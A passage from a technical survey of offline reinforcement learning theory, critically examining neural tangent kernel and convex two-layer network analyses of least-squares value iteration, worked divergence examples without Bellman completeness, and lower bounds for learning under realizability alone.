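up to logarithms. One factor of H comes from the range of the values and another from adding up the errors of H steps. For H = 10, κ = 4 and d̃ = 10, a loss of at most 10% of the largest value requires about 160 million episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

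The remaining √H comes from data splitting. VIPeR divides the episodes into H batches of n = N/H, and the regression for step h uses only the step-h transitions from its own batch. The last step gets the earliest episodes, so the value function in each regression's targets depends only on episodes older than the ones that regression uses. The noise in the targets therefore has mean zero even if the logging policy changed in response to earlier episodes. Nguyen-Tang and Arora accept the extra √H because a bound that holds for all possible targets at once would add a covering-number term that grows with a power of n.

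If d̃ stays constant, halving the error takes four times as much data, whatever the number of inputs. But d̃ can grow with n. In the paper's worst-case estimate, it grows as n^((d+1)/(2d)), slightly faster than √n, so the bound increases with more data. That estimate treats the decay of the kernel's eigenvalues by polynomial degree as decay by rank. Counting the many independent polynomials of each degree gives n^((d−1)/d), which is larger for d > 3. The theorem is informative only if the data are concentrated enough for d̃ to grow more slowly than √n.

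The closure condition is also strong. For every function V with values between 0 and H + 1, the Bellman image must have the form

f(x) = ∫ c(w)·x 1[w·x ≥ 0] dw,

where ‖c(w)‖ is at most B times the density of the starting weights at w. This is an infinitely wide network whose distance from its starting point is limited. Since V is arbitrary, the transition probabilities themselves must have roughly this form, as in a linear MDP with infinitely many features. Deterministic motion through a continuous state space violates the condition, because a V with a jump then has an image with a jump, while every f of this form is continuous.

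The missing bias terms restrict the class further. Because max(u, 0) = u/2 + |u|/2, a network of this kind can compute only a linear function plus an even one, so it cannot represent the cube of a coordinate on the whole sphere. Adding a constant entry to x before scaling it to length 1 removes this restriction.

### How wide the network has to be

Within a distance R of W₀, the network and the linear model differ by at most order R^(4/3) m^(−1/6) √(ln m). The proof cannot take R to be small, since fitting n noisy targets may move the weights by a distance of order √n H√d̃. The discrepancy also accumulates over the n transitions during training. To keep the total below 1, the proof requires

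m ≥ n⁶R⁸ ln³m, up to constants.

With R of order √n, this is about n¹⁰, and the other factors in R contribute H⁸d̃⁴. A separate condition, which keeps the inner products of the features close to the kernel, also requires about n¹⁰. (The paper prints a factor of (H+1)² in that condition, but the accuracy chosen in its proof leads to (H+1)⁸.)

Even this width is too small for the theorem as stated. The proof only bounds the discrepancy between the network and the linear model by 1 at each step, but the theorem's remainder is of order 1/n. By the same formula, reducing the discrepancy to order 1/n requires a width of about n¹⁶.

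The treatment of ζ also has a gap. The printed algorithm draws d random numbers for it, but the penalty and the calculation of how much the predictions spread both need one for each of the md weights. A vector of that size has length about σ√(md), whereas the proof uses a bound that grows only like √d. With the full vector, the penalty pulls each hidden unit's weights about σ√d away from their starting values, which have length 1. The network then leaves the region where it is nearly linear, no matter how wide the network is.

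A small change to the algorithm appears to fix this. One can train with the ordinary penalty λ‖W − W₀‖², add the fixed random function z(x) = g(x)ᵀζ to the noisy targets, and subtract z from the trained network's predictions. The two versions make identical predictions in the linear model, but in the modified version the distance the weights have to move no longer grows with m.

The earlier NTK analysis that Nguyen-Tang and colleagues compared with their sparse class also needs a width of about n¹⁰, while the sparse class needs about n^(2/5). For n = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, these widths are 10³⁰ and about 16. The wide network has a provable training procedure, which the sparse one lacks, but no computer could store the wide network's weights.

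### The one-step case

*Offline Neural Contextual Bandits* (Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) gives the earlier analysis. In a contextual bandit, an action brings a reward but does not affect later states, so there is a single regression and no chain of targets. The paper's algorithm, NeuraLCB, goes through the log once and takes one gradient step per observation. Before each step, it records the policy that maximises the predicted reward minus β times the uncertainty √(gᵀΛ⁻¹g), computed from suitably scaled gradients. Each recorded policy depends only on earlier observations, so the next observation tests it on data not used to choose it. The algorithm returns one of the n recorded policies at random, with an expected loss of order κ√d̃/√n.

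The theorem assumes no particular form for the reward function and requires the data to cover only the optimal policy. It is doubtful that this coverage is enough, because the theorem sets the penalty weight β proportional to 1/√m, and at the required network width m the penalty is practically zero and the method almost greedy. Suppose a clinic always prescribed the best drug, and for some patients an untried drug resembles a treatment that worked very well for others. The log covers the optimal policy, but a greedy rule may choose the untried drug however long the log is. In their experiments, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues chose β from values between 0.01 and 10, so the penalty had an effect.

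### When the targets move during training

LSVI keeps the targets fixed during each regression. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead recomputes them at every gradient step:

W ← W − s (f(x) − r − γf(x′)) ∇f(x),

where s is the step size and x′ is the next state-action pair. This update is not the gradient of any loss function, and with non-linear models it can diverge.

Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima*, proved that temporal-difference learning converges for sufficiently wide networks. Their algorithm keeps the weights in a ball around W₀ and averages them over all steps, as does the shallow-network method in Fan and colleagues' appendix. They measure error as the mean-squared difference between the fitted function and its Bellman image projected onto the function class. After T steps, this error goes to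 zero at a rate of 1/T with exact expected updates and 1/√T with sampled transitions. As in VIPeR, the proof compares the network with a linear model.

The analysis of policy evaluation assumes that the data come from the stationary distribution of the policy being evaluated. A short calculation for the linear model shows why this matters. If f is the difference between the current function and the solution, the expected update reduces it when

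E[f(x)(f(x) − γf(x′))] > 0.

Under the stationary distribution, x and x′ have the same distribution, so the left-hand side is at least (1 − γ)E[f(x)²]. In an offline dataset, the mean square of f can be larger at x′ than at x. If it is more than 1/γ² times as large, the left-hand side can be negative.

*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) analyses offline policy evaluation with infinitely wide networks and TD updates. To ensure convergence, it assumes that Θ(X,X) − γΘ(X′,X) is positive definite, where Θ is the tangent kernel and X and X′ are the logged and next state-action pairs. LSVI keeps the targets fixed during each regression, so training depends only on Θ(X,X). This matrix is positive semidefinite for any dataset, so each regression converges. LSVI still needs the closure condition to control what happens from one regression to the next.

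### Experiments with narrow networks

Nguyen-Tang and Arora tested VIPeR on three kinds of problems. The first was a linear MDP with two states, 100 actions and episodes of 20 to 80 steps. They used linear models with ten features and averaged the results over 30 runs. A greedy method without pessimism failed. A method that computes the uncertainty explicitly did better than the linear version of VIPeR when there were fewer than 400 episodes of data, and about equally well when there were more.

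The second kind was a set of three contextual bandit problems, each with ten actions. Two used artificial rewards such as cos(3s·θₐ), where s is a state with 16 entries and θₐ is a random direction for action a. The third rewarded the correct label for a picture of a handwritten digit. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units. VIPeR had the lowest loss on all three problems, averaged over five runs, and its loss fell as the ensemble grew from 1 to 200 networks. VIPeR's time to choose an action did not depend on the amount of data, whereas NeuraLCB's increased with more data.

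The third test used 15 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots, with five runs on each. VIPeR's average normalised score was 78.2, compared with 74.4 for PBRL, an earlier ensemble method, and 67.4 for conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of actions outside the data. Two datasets account for almost two-thirds of VIPeR's lead over PBRL. On one of them, PBRL averaged 75.3 with a standard deviation of 31.2, while VIPeR averaged 99.4.

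These results support the use of noise and a minimum over an ensemble, but they do not test the theorem. The networks were about 28 orders of magnitude narrower than the required n¹⁰ for n = 1,000. The experiments used the Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent and did not split the data. The D4RL experiments also added a penalty on the values of actions outside the data, because the method struggled to learn a good policy without it.

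### Features that do not change

In the nearly linear regime, the features are those of a random network, and training only determines how they are weighted. This limits what the network can learn from a given amount of data. The kernel K depends only on the angle between two inputs, so it treats all directions alike.

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the sphere in 16 dimensions, and part of the value function is a fourth-degree pattern along one unknown direction. That sphere has 3,740 linearly independent patterns of degree four. A kernel fit to n observations is a weighted sum of n functions that do not depend on the targets, so averaged over the possible directions, it can capture at most n/3,740 of the pattern, or 10% with 374 observations. An ordinary network can turn its hidden weights towards the right direction, which takes only 16 numbers to describe.

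In their bandit experiments, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues ran a pessimistic linear model on the gradient features of an untrained network, which is the model that the NTK describes at finite width. It failed on almost every dataset, while NeuraLCB, which trains the same architecture, did best overall. The comparison is imperfect because the networks had only 20 or 100 hidden units, far from the infinite-width kernel, and because the matrix Λ was replaced by its diagonal, which can make a linear fit much worse. Still, the result agrees with the calculation above and suggests that the success of trained networks in these tests depends on changes in the features that the theory rules out.

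St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, make the kernel analysis more realistic in other respects by allowing the batch of data to change during training and holding the targets fixed between updates, as DQN does. For deterministic environments, they derive a formula for the value function at any time during training. The formula still requires infinite width, where they prove the kernel stays constant even as the batches change. *AdamO* (2026), which proposes an optimiser for offline reinforcement learning, also uses the tangent kernel to describe how a change in the weights alters the network's predictions.

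## Two-layer networks trained by convex optimisation

A second way to remove the attainable-minimiser assumption applies to networks with one hidden layer. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) proves that training such a network with weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, is equivalent to a convex problem, so a standard solver can find the global minimum. *On the Global Convergence of Fitted Q-Iteration with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization* (Gaur, Agarwal and Aggarwal, 2022) uses this result for every regression in LSVI.

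### Three points on a line

Suppose the training inputs are x = −1, 0 and 1. A hidden unit computes max(ax + b, 0), so at each input it is either active, with output ax + b, or inactive, with output 0. Since ax + b changes sign at most once along the line, the active inputs form a block at one end. This leaves six possible sets of active inputs: none, {−1}, {−1, 0}, all three, {0, 1} and {1}. The sets {0} and {−1, 1} are impossible.

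Within one pattern, the outputs are linear in the weights. For the pattern {0, 1}, the outputs are 0, b and a + b, and the weights that produce it satisfy the linear inequalities b − a ≤ 0, b ≥ 0 and a + b ≥ 0. If two units have the same pattern and their output weights have the same sign, one unit can replace both, because the sum of their weights satisfies the same inequalities. A network therefore needs at most two units per pattern, one for each sign.

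For n inputs, let X be the matrix with one input per row, including a constant entry for b. Let Dᵢ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every input in the i-th pattern and a 0 for the others. The convex problem is to minimise

½‖Σᵢ DᵢX(vᵢ − wᵢ) − y‖² + β Σᵢ (‖vᵢ‖ + ‖wᵢ‖),

where vᵢ and wᵢ must satisfy the inequalities of pattern i. They are the weights of the units that count positively and negatively. The penalty follows from weight decay, which charges (β/2)(‖u‖² + c²) for a unit with hidden weights u and output weight c. Doubling u and halving c leaves the network unchanged, and the cheapest rescaling of this kind costs β‖u‖|c|. For the three points, the problem has 24 variables and 36 inequalities.

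With targets 1, 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the solution is

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.8 max(x, 0) + 0.8 max(−x, 0).

This network outputs 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, with an objective of 0.185. Convex duality can prove that this is optimal. If a vector z satisfies |Σⱼ zⱼ max(axⱼ + b, 0)| ≤ β for every unit with a² + b² ≤ 1, then no network of any width has an objective below ½‖y‖² − ½‖y − z‖². The vector z = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) satisfies the condition and gives a bound of exactly 0.185. Pilanci and Ergen point out that such a bound also limits how far the objective of a network trained by gradient descent is from the minimum. But checking the condition on z can require going through every pattern.

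The equivalence holds only if the network has at least as many hidden units as the convex solution uses (three in this example). A network with two units cannot reach 0.185, and its training problem remains non-convex. The one-weight network in which gradient descent got stuck was also too narrow. Pilanci and Ergen show that n + 1 units are always enough.

Weight decay also guarantees that a minimiser exists, because the penalty grows without bound as the weights grow. But the penalised minimiser does not have the lowest training loss. In the example, its mean squared error is 0.01, while an exact fit is possible, so it has an optimisation gap η of 0.01 under the definition used for LSVI.

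### How many patterns there are

If X has rank r, the number of patterns is at most

2[C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, r−1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the three points, r is 2 and the formula gives 2(1 + 2) = 6. With four input variables and a constant, r is 5 and the count grows like n⁴. A thousand transitions allow up to 83 billion patterns, and a million allow about 8 × 10²².

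Pilanci and Ergen bound the computation needed to solve the full problem by a multiple of d³r³(n/r)³ʳ, where d is the number of columns of X. This bound is polynomial in n for fixed rank r, but for a thousand transitions of rank 5 it is already about 5 × 10³⁸. If the rank equals n, all 2ⁿ patterns can occur. The problem can remain when the data lie on a low-dimensional curved surface, because rank measures linear dimension and such data can have full rank.

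In practice, one samples patterns by drawing random vectors g and recording which entries of Xg are positive, then solves the convex problem for those patterns only. *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (Kim and Pilanci, 2024) studies how much this worsens the solution. In one experiment, with 300 observations and ten inputs, the full problem would have about 30¹⁰ variables, but around 30 sampled patterns were enough to optimise the objective well.

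The theorem assumes independent Gaussian inputs and a fixed ratio of observations to inputs. The number of sampled patterns must be of order ln n or of the order of the number of units in the full solution, whichever is larger. With high probability, the sampled problem's minimum is then at most C√(ln 2n) times the true minimum. For the same 300 observations and a failure parameter of 0.05, the theorem requires at least 58,000 patterns, far more than the experiment used.

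A guarantee of this form is too weak for LSVI. For n = 300 and C = 1, the factor is about 2.5. If noise keeps the lowest possible mean squared error at 0.04, the sampled solution may have an error of 0.10, so η may be 0.06. For γ = 0.9 and κ = 4, the evaluation bound required an η of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ to keep the value error below 0.1. Kim and Pilanci note that the difference between the two minima typically vanishes as β goes to zero, because the true minimum also goes to zero. But a network with zero training error has also fitted the noise. The theorem's inputs also differ from those of a typical decision problem, which has a few variables and far more transitions.

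### The algorithm

Gaur and colleagues assume finitely many actions and inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each of the K rounds has four steps.

1. Draw n new state-action pairs from a distribution ν, and obtain a reward and a next state for each from a simulator.
2. Build the usual targets with the maximum over actions.
3. Sample a set of patterns and minimise ‖Σᵢ DᵢXuᵢ − y‖² by T steps of projected gradient descent, keeping the sum of the absolute weights below H.
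4. Write each uᵢ as vᵢ − wᵢ, where both parts satisfy the inequalities of pattern i, and turn the parts into hidden units.

Step 3 leaves out the inequalities, which makes the problem easier to solve but changes the weights. In the three-point example, take the pattern {0, 1} with a = 0 and b = 1. The outputs are 0, 1 and 1. No single ReLU unit can produce these, but two units can, as max(x + 1, 0) − max(x, 0). The printed algorithm rules out this solution because it requires one of vᵢ and wᵢ to be zero, so the algorithm needs two units per pattern. The total length of the weight vectors rises from 1 to about 2.4, so the limit in step 3 no longer bounds the weights of the final network. For Gaussian data, Kim and Pilanci prove that the split increases the total length by at most a factor of order √(ln n).

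### The bound and its permanent terms

Let φ bound how much more often any sequence of policies visits a state-action pair than ν does, as κ did before. For rewards of at most 1, the theorem bounds the expected loss of the greedy policy by

ε + 2φγH²(√ε_bias + ε_D).

The first term is the error from using only K rounds, n samples per round and T gradient steps. It can be reduced to order ε with K of order H ln(φH²/ε), and n and T both of order φ²H⁴/ε². The paper states the total number of samples as H⁴/ε² up to logarithmic factors. This omits the factor K, which is of order H, and treats some quantities that also grow with H as constants.

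The other two terms do not shrink with more data. ε_bias is the mean squared error of the best network for a regression target, and ε_D is the average absolute difference between the networks fitted with all patterns and with the sampled ones. For φ = 4 and γ = 0.9, the bound multiplies √ε_bias + ε_D by 720, so a sum of 0.01 adds 7.2 to the bound, when the largest possible loss is 10. Gaur and colleagues expect ε_D to be "negligible in practice" when the number of patterns is about the number of inputs, but they cite only experiments and leave the analysis to future work.

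Read literally, the assumption behind ε_bias requires that every bounded function have a network close to it under every distribution. If a function jumps from 0 to H, any continuous network is wrong by about H/2 or more next to the jump, so ε_bias is at least H²/4 and the bound is useless for γ above 1/2. The proof only needs networks that approximate the Bellman images of the fitted networks well under ν. This weaker condition is approximate Bellman completeness, with ε_bias as the square of an inherent Bellman error. The bound is still large for MDPs where this approximation is poor, although the paper emphasises that it makes no linear or low-rank assumptions on the MDP.

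### Why the rate does not depend on the dimension

Gaur and colleagues obtain a sample requirement of 1/ε², lower than the ε^(−2−d/α) required for α-smooth targets of d variables, because they keep the network class fixed and leave its approximation error in the bound.

Suppose a network with M weights can approximate a target function of ten variables with smoothness 2 to within M^(−0.2), and the noise adds an error of √(M/n). Reducing both errors to 0.1 takes 100,000 weights and 10 million observations. Halving both again takes 32 times as many weights and 128 times as much data, which matches the usual nonparametric rate. If M stays fixed, four times as much data halves the noise error in any dimension, but the approximation error stays at 0.1.

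The proof limits the size of the weights rather than their number. It bounds the Rademacher complexity of the class by 2B/√n, where B is the largest allowed norm of the weight vector, so the input dimension does not appear. This works only if B stays constant as n grows, and the result therefore relies on the assumption that networks with bounded weights approximate every target to within a fixed error. If that error had to shrink for general smooth targets, the weights would have to grow, and the bound would again depend on the dimension.

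Even with this assumption, the proof does not establish the 1/ε² rate, which the abstract of the 2023 conference version calls "order-optimal". The complexity bound shows that the expected squared loss is within order 1/√n of the best in the class, so the root-mean-square error is at most order n^(−1/4) above the approximation error. Gaur and colleagues instead multiply the excess loss by a constant C_k to bound the average absolute error. If the best network matches the target and the fitted one is off by 0.1 everywhere, the excess loss is 0.01 and C_k must be 10. If the fitted network is off by 0.01, C_k must be 100. Since C_k grows as the error shrinks, the argument supports only a 1/ε⁴ rate, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

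A similar constant guarantees that a small excess training loss means a small change in the weights. This constant may not exist when the sampled patterns have more weights than there are transitions, because very different weights can then give the same loss.

*An L² Analysis of Reinforcement Learning in High Dimensions* (2021) proves the slower rate for fitted Q-iteration with regularised two-layer networks. It assumes targets in Barron space, which contains the functions that an infinitely wide two-layer network can compute with a limited total weight. With Hn samples from episodes of H steps, the bound is of order H³|A|^(1/4)n^(−1/4), where |A| is the number of actions, and it does not depend on the number of state variables. For exact minimisers over networks of a fixed size, the covering-number argument for sparse networks gives a rate of 1/ε². The amount of data needed is then proportional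 to the number of weights, and the approximation error remains.

### Fresh samples and later extensions

The theorem requires n new independent transitions in each round, drawn from a simulator that can start from any state-action pair, so it does not cover LSVI that reuses a fixed dataset in every round. For φ = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, this means 73 separate batches, which an offline learner would have to obtain by splitting its dataset. Gaur and colleagues suggest storing transitions and sampling from the store, but they do not analyse the dependence this creates. They list removing the simulator as an open problem.

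*On the Global Convergence of Natural Actor-Critic with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the simulator with data the learner collects by acting. Its actor-critic method alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and adjusting the policy's parameters to increase that value. It estimates the value with the same convex fit, applied to consecutive transitions generated by the current policy. The stated sample complexity is H⁴/ε⁴ up to logarithms, for the best policy found during the run. The bound again contains permanent terms for approximation and for sampled patterns, plus one for the limits of the policy class. This method is not offline either, because every round collects new data.

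*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gattami, 2024) applies the convex fit to control problems with continuous states and actions, again with new data in every episode. The theorem bounds the distance between the limiting weights and the optimal ones by a multiple of the weight-decay parameter. Its proof treats the list of patterns as fixed, although the patterns change between episodes as the visited states change. In a test on a one-dimensional system, the learned controller's cost after 1,000 episodes was between 4% and 23% above a lower bound, depending on the starting state.

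*Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) derives a convex problem for three-layer networks. The problem needs separate weights for each pair of first-layer and second-layer patterns, so sampling a thousand patterns per layer gives a million pairs. Gaur and colleagues list extending their LSVI result beyond two layers as an open problem.

In *Closing the Gap*, the group's next actor-critic paper, Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024) replace the convex problem with stochastic gradient steps, which lets them train a value network of any depth. They keep the weights within a fixed distance of their starting values. In each round, the current policy collects a batch of transitions, and training samples from that batch at random. They state a sample complexity of 1/ε³, up to logarithmic factors, for the final policy with continuous states and actions.

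## Failures that remain when every regression is solved exactly

Convex training and very wide networks can remove the optimisation gap η. But LSVI can fail even if η is zero in every round, because the Bellman operator can produce regression targets that the function class cannot represent. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) lists several known failures of this kind. One of them, from a 1996 paper by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, is small enough to work through by hand.

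### A sequence of exact regressions that diverges

There are two states and no decisions to make. State 1 always moves to state 2, and state 2 always stays there. All rewards are zero, so both states have a true value of zero. The function class is linear in a single feature that equals 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. A weight of w therefore gives the values w and 2w, and w = 0 gives the true value function. Half of the data come from each state.

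Both states lead to state 2, so if the current weight is w, every target is 2γw. The next weight w′ minimises

(w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 2γw)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w′ = 6γw, so the exact update is w ← (6γ/5)w. If γ is above 5/6, the weight grows in every round. At γ = 0.95 it grows by a factor of 1.14:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 1 | 1.14 | 3.7 | 13.7 | 700 | 490,000 |

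The only flaw in this problem is that the class is not closed under the Bellman operator. The targets contain no noise, the class is realizable, and κ is at most 2. The Bellman image of the function (w, 2w) is (2γw, 2γw), and the class contains no constant function other than zero. With w = 1 and γ = 0.95, both targets are 1.9, and the best fit is 1.14 in state 1 and 2.28 in state 2. The next targets depend only on state 2, where the fit is too high.

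The theorems for networks cap the output at H, which is 20 here. With that cap, the weight stops growing at 10, and LSVI estimates the value of state 2 as 20, the largest value possible, when the true value is zero.

### Why a larger network need not be complete

In this example, adding a constant feature would make the class complete, because it would then contain every function on the two states. With a continuous state, enlarging the class may not help. Suppose the state is a number s between 0 and 1, the reward is zero and the next state is 1 − |1 − 2s|. This map stretches the interval to twice its length and folds it back. If f is a zigzag with N straight pieces, its Bellman image is γ times a zigzag with 2N pieces.

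A ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer of N units computes functions with at most N + 1 pieces, so it can match only about half of that image. A network twice as wide can represent the whole image, but the wider class also contains zigzags with 2N pieces, whose images have 4N pieces. The inherent Bellman error therefore does not shrink as the width grows. Adding a layer has the same problem, because each image needs one more layer than the function it came from. Random transitions with a smooth density blur the zigzags, so Besov dynamic closure is plausible for noisy systems.

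### Lower bounds for every algorithm

LSVI diverges in the first example, but another method solves the same problem by minimising the Bellman error directly, letting the targets change along with the fit. The loss is then (w − 2γw)² + (2w − 2γw)², which is minimised at w = 0. With random transitions, however, this loss also contains the variance term that led to the wrong policy in the discussion of DQN.

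*Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, by Chen and Jiang, analyses a correction that Antos and colleagues used in 2008, which estimates the variance with a second regression over another class G and subtracts it. The original class then only has to contain Q⋆, but G has to contain the Bellman images of all the original class's members, so a completeness assumption remains. Chen and Jiang conjectured that no algorithm can succeed with only realizability and a bounded κ. They could not prove this, but they showed that two general styles of proof cannot work.

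*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proved a similar result under a weaker coverage condition. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) then proved the conjecture itself. Both papers assume that the function class contains Q^π for every policy π, which is stronger than realizability. In the table, S is the number of states and C is a bound on κ.

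| Result | Function class | Coverage | Transitions needed, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Linear in d features | Best possible coverage of the features | (d/2)^H |
| Foster and colleagues, any data distribution | Two functions | κ ≤ 16 | S^(1/3) |
| Foster and colleagues, data generated by policies | Two functions | κ ≤ C, for any C ≥ 64 | The smallest of S^(1/3)/(ln S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^H |

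### Values that double at every step

Wang and colleagues measure coverage by the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix Σ. They assume that this eigenvalue equals 1/d, the largest value possible when no feature vector is longer than 1. For a single regression, such data would give accurate predictions at every state-action pair.

A simplified construction with one action shows why solving each regression exactly is not enough when regressions are chained. An episode has 20 steps. At each step there are four ordinary states, with feature vectors (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,0,1), and a hub with feature vector (½,½,½,½). Every state leads to the hub of the next step. The data contain each ordinary state equally often but no hubs. Ordinary states give no reward before the last step, where they give +1 or −1 at random, with a mean of either zero or about one in a million.

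Because values are linear in the features, a hub's value is half the sum of the four ordinary values at its step, or twice the value of one ordinary state. The hubs' rewards are set to make this true and do not appear in the data. An ordinary state has the same value as the next hub, so values double with every step back from the end, and the first hub's value is 2²⁰ times the mean reward in the last step. That mean is either 0 or 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, so the first hub's value is either 0 or 1. An algorithm needs about a trillion observations to distinguish the two means.

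With k ordinary states per step, values grow by a factor of √k per step and the data requirement is of order k^H. The theorem has d/2 in place of k. Its hard instances have two actions and only about dH states, so a huge state space does not cause the exponential data requirement. Wang and colleagues note that LSVI with linear regression is unbiased on these instances but has variance exponential in the horizon.

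The same coverage is enough if the class is complete. Duan and Wang's mismatch m is then at most d, and the data requirement is polynomial in the horizon. In the simplified construction, completeness fails because the unknown hub rewards fit only the true values. For other weights, the Bellman image does not give a hub twice the value of an ordinary state.

The result extends to policy learning. Wang and colleagues add an initial choice between a fixed reward of 0.5 and entering the hard instance, so choosing well requires knowing the instance's value.

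### Hidden groups of states

In the simplified construction κ is infinite, because the data never contain the hubs that the policy visits. Foster and colleagues prove that bounding κ does not remove the difficulty. Their MDPs have a start state, a very large number of middle states, and four end states, W, X, Y and Z, which repeat forever with a fixed reward. Some of the middle states are "planted", and the learner does not know which. In the start state, action 1 leads to W, and action 2 leads to a random planted state. Actions have no effect anywhere else. The true MDP belongs to one of two families:

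| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X (otherwise Y) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z (otherwise Y) | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in X, Y and Z | 1, 0, 1/3 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Reward per step in W | 3γ/8 | 3γ/8 |
| Better action in the start state | 1 | 2 |

Planted and unplanted states have the same value, γH/4 in family 1 and γH/2 in family 2. The value function therefore does not depend on which states are planted, and a class of two functions, f₁ for family 1 and f₂ for family 2, is realizable.

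Half of the transitions in the data start from middle states, chosen uniformly, and the rest start from W, X, Y or the start state. None start from Z, so its reward is unknown. The coverage condition still holds, because no policy can reach Z or an unplanted state. κ is 16.

In both families, a random middle state leads to X with probability 1/8, to Z with probability 3/8 and to Y with probability 1/2, so the learner can tell the families apart only by seeing the same middle state more than once. For instance, two visits to one state both lead to X with probability 1/32 in family 1 and 1/16 in family 2. With a trillion middle states and 100,000 transitions, the chance that any middle state appears twice is about 0.1%. The theorem guarantees failure only up to about 500 transitions for that many states, so the true limit appears to be much higher. Choosing the wrong action loses about 12%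 of the largest possible value at γ = 0.99.

Exact LSVI fails even with unlimited data, so it does worse than this limit alone implies. Suppose the truth is family 2 and the iteration starts from f₁, which gives Z a value of H/3. The targets then average γH/2 at planted states and γH/6 at unplanted ones. A quarter of the middle states are planted, so the overall average is γH/4, which is the value f₁ gives to a middle state. The regression therefore returns f₁ in every round, and the greedy policy wrongly takes action 1. The same failure occurs if the truth is family 1 and the iteration starts from f₂.

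A class complete for every MDP in the family would need a separate function for each possible set of planted states. With 100 middle states, 25 of them planted, there are about 2.4 × 10²³ such sets. The logarithm of this number grows in proportion to the number of states, so the bound for complete classes, which is proportional to ln|F|, has no advantage over estimating each state separately.

Foster and colleagues use data from a mixture of policies in their second theorem, which addresses the possible objection that logs of real decisions do not contain unreachable states. They replace Z with another layer of planted and unplanted states and repeat this many times, so that the probability of reaching the final Z is exponentially small. The theorem's bound is weak when coverage is moderately good, because the term 2^(C/32) is about a million for C = 640 but only 4 for C = 64.

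An agent that can act in the environment solves the problem easily by trying action 2 a few times. It is an open question whether whole logged trajectories would help more than separate transitions. The first theorem also holds for policy evaluation, which affects how one chooses between finished policies. Jiang and Xie stress that realizability is often insufficient for evaluation and testing as well as for learning.

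A stronger coverage assumption can replace completeness. Foster and colleagues cite a 2021 algorithm by Xie and Jiang that requires only realizability if P(s′|s,a) is at most a constant times μ(s′) for all s, a and s′. The hidden-group construction violates this condition because unplanted states lead to Z and no transition in the data starts from Z.

### Changing the weights in the regression

Van der Laan and Kallus keep FQE and change only the weight of each transition in the regression. They trace the divergence to a mismatch in how distance is measured. Regression finds the closest function in F under the data distribution, but the Bellman operator is a contraction when errors are measured by their maximum or weighted by how often the policy visits each state. In the two-state example, the mean square of f is 2.5w² at the logged states and 4w² at the next states, so an error can grow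 by a factor of √1.6 in one step, which is more than a discount factor of 0.95 can offset.

Their remedy is to weight the regression by the policy's discounted visits. Let ξ be the distribution obtained by drawing a state from the data and an action from π. Let d_β be the distribution of state-action pairs when π starts from ξ and later steps count less by a factor of β each. It satisfies

d_β = (1−β)ξ + β d_βP^π,

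where d_βP^π is the distribution one step later. Since both terms are non-negative, d_βP^π is at most d_β/β at every pair. For any f, averaging over the next step can only reduce the mean square, so

‖P^πf‖² ≤ E_{d_βP^π}[f²] ≤ ‖f‖²/β,

with both norms taken under d_β. The Bellman operator T^π therefore shrinks distances by a factor of γ/√β or better, which is below 1 if β exceeds γ². Finding the closest function in a closed convex class never increases distances. With these weights, one round of FQE is a contraction, whether or not the class is complete.

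In the two-state example with β = γ = 0.95, weighting the states by the policy's visits puts 2.5% of the weight on state 1 and 97.5% on state 2. The exact update becomes w ← 0.956w, so w falls from 1 to about 0.01 after 100 rounds.

When Q^π is not in the class, the iteration converges to a function whose distance from Q^π is at most 1/(1 − γ/√β) times that of the best function in the class. This factor is large, about 40 for β = γ = 0.95, but it multiplies only the error in approximating Q^π. Bounds based on inherent Bellman error require the class to approximate well the image of each of its functions under the Bellman operator.

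The argument relies on convexity, but ordinary networks of a fixed width do not form a convex class. In the one-weight network, for example, changing the targets by 0.1 changed the best fit's values by up to 1. Van der Laan and Kallus also assume exact minimisation, and note that an extension to non-convex network classes would have to control the optimisation error.

### What the weights cost

The weight of a pair is the density ratio d_β/μ, which an offline learner has to estimate. Errors in the weights matter only where the class cannot represent the Bellman image. The extra error in each round is the root-mean-square of the relative weight error times the distance between the Bellman image and its best fit. If the class is complete, that distance is zero and any positive weights work. In the two-state example, the iteration still converges if state 1 has up to 18% of the weight, over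 seven times the correct share.

Realizability also helps because it makes the second factor zero at Q^π. For functions of four variables with smoothness 2, the effect of the weight error becomes quadratic, so a weight error of 0.1 adds a term of order 0.01, ignoring constants. Even perfect weights increase the statistical error, because the regression gives more weight to some transitions than others. With the weights in the two-state example, 0.05 and 1.95, n transitions provide only about as much information as 0.53n equally weighted ones.

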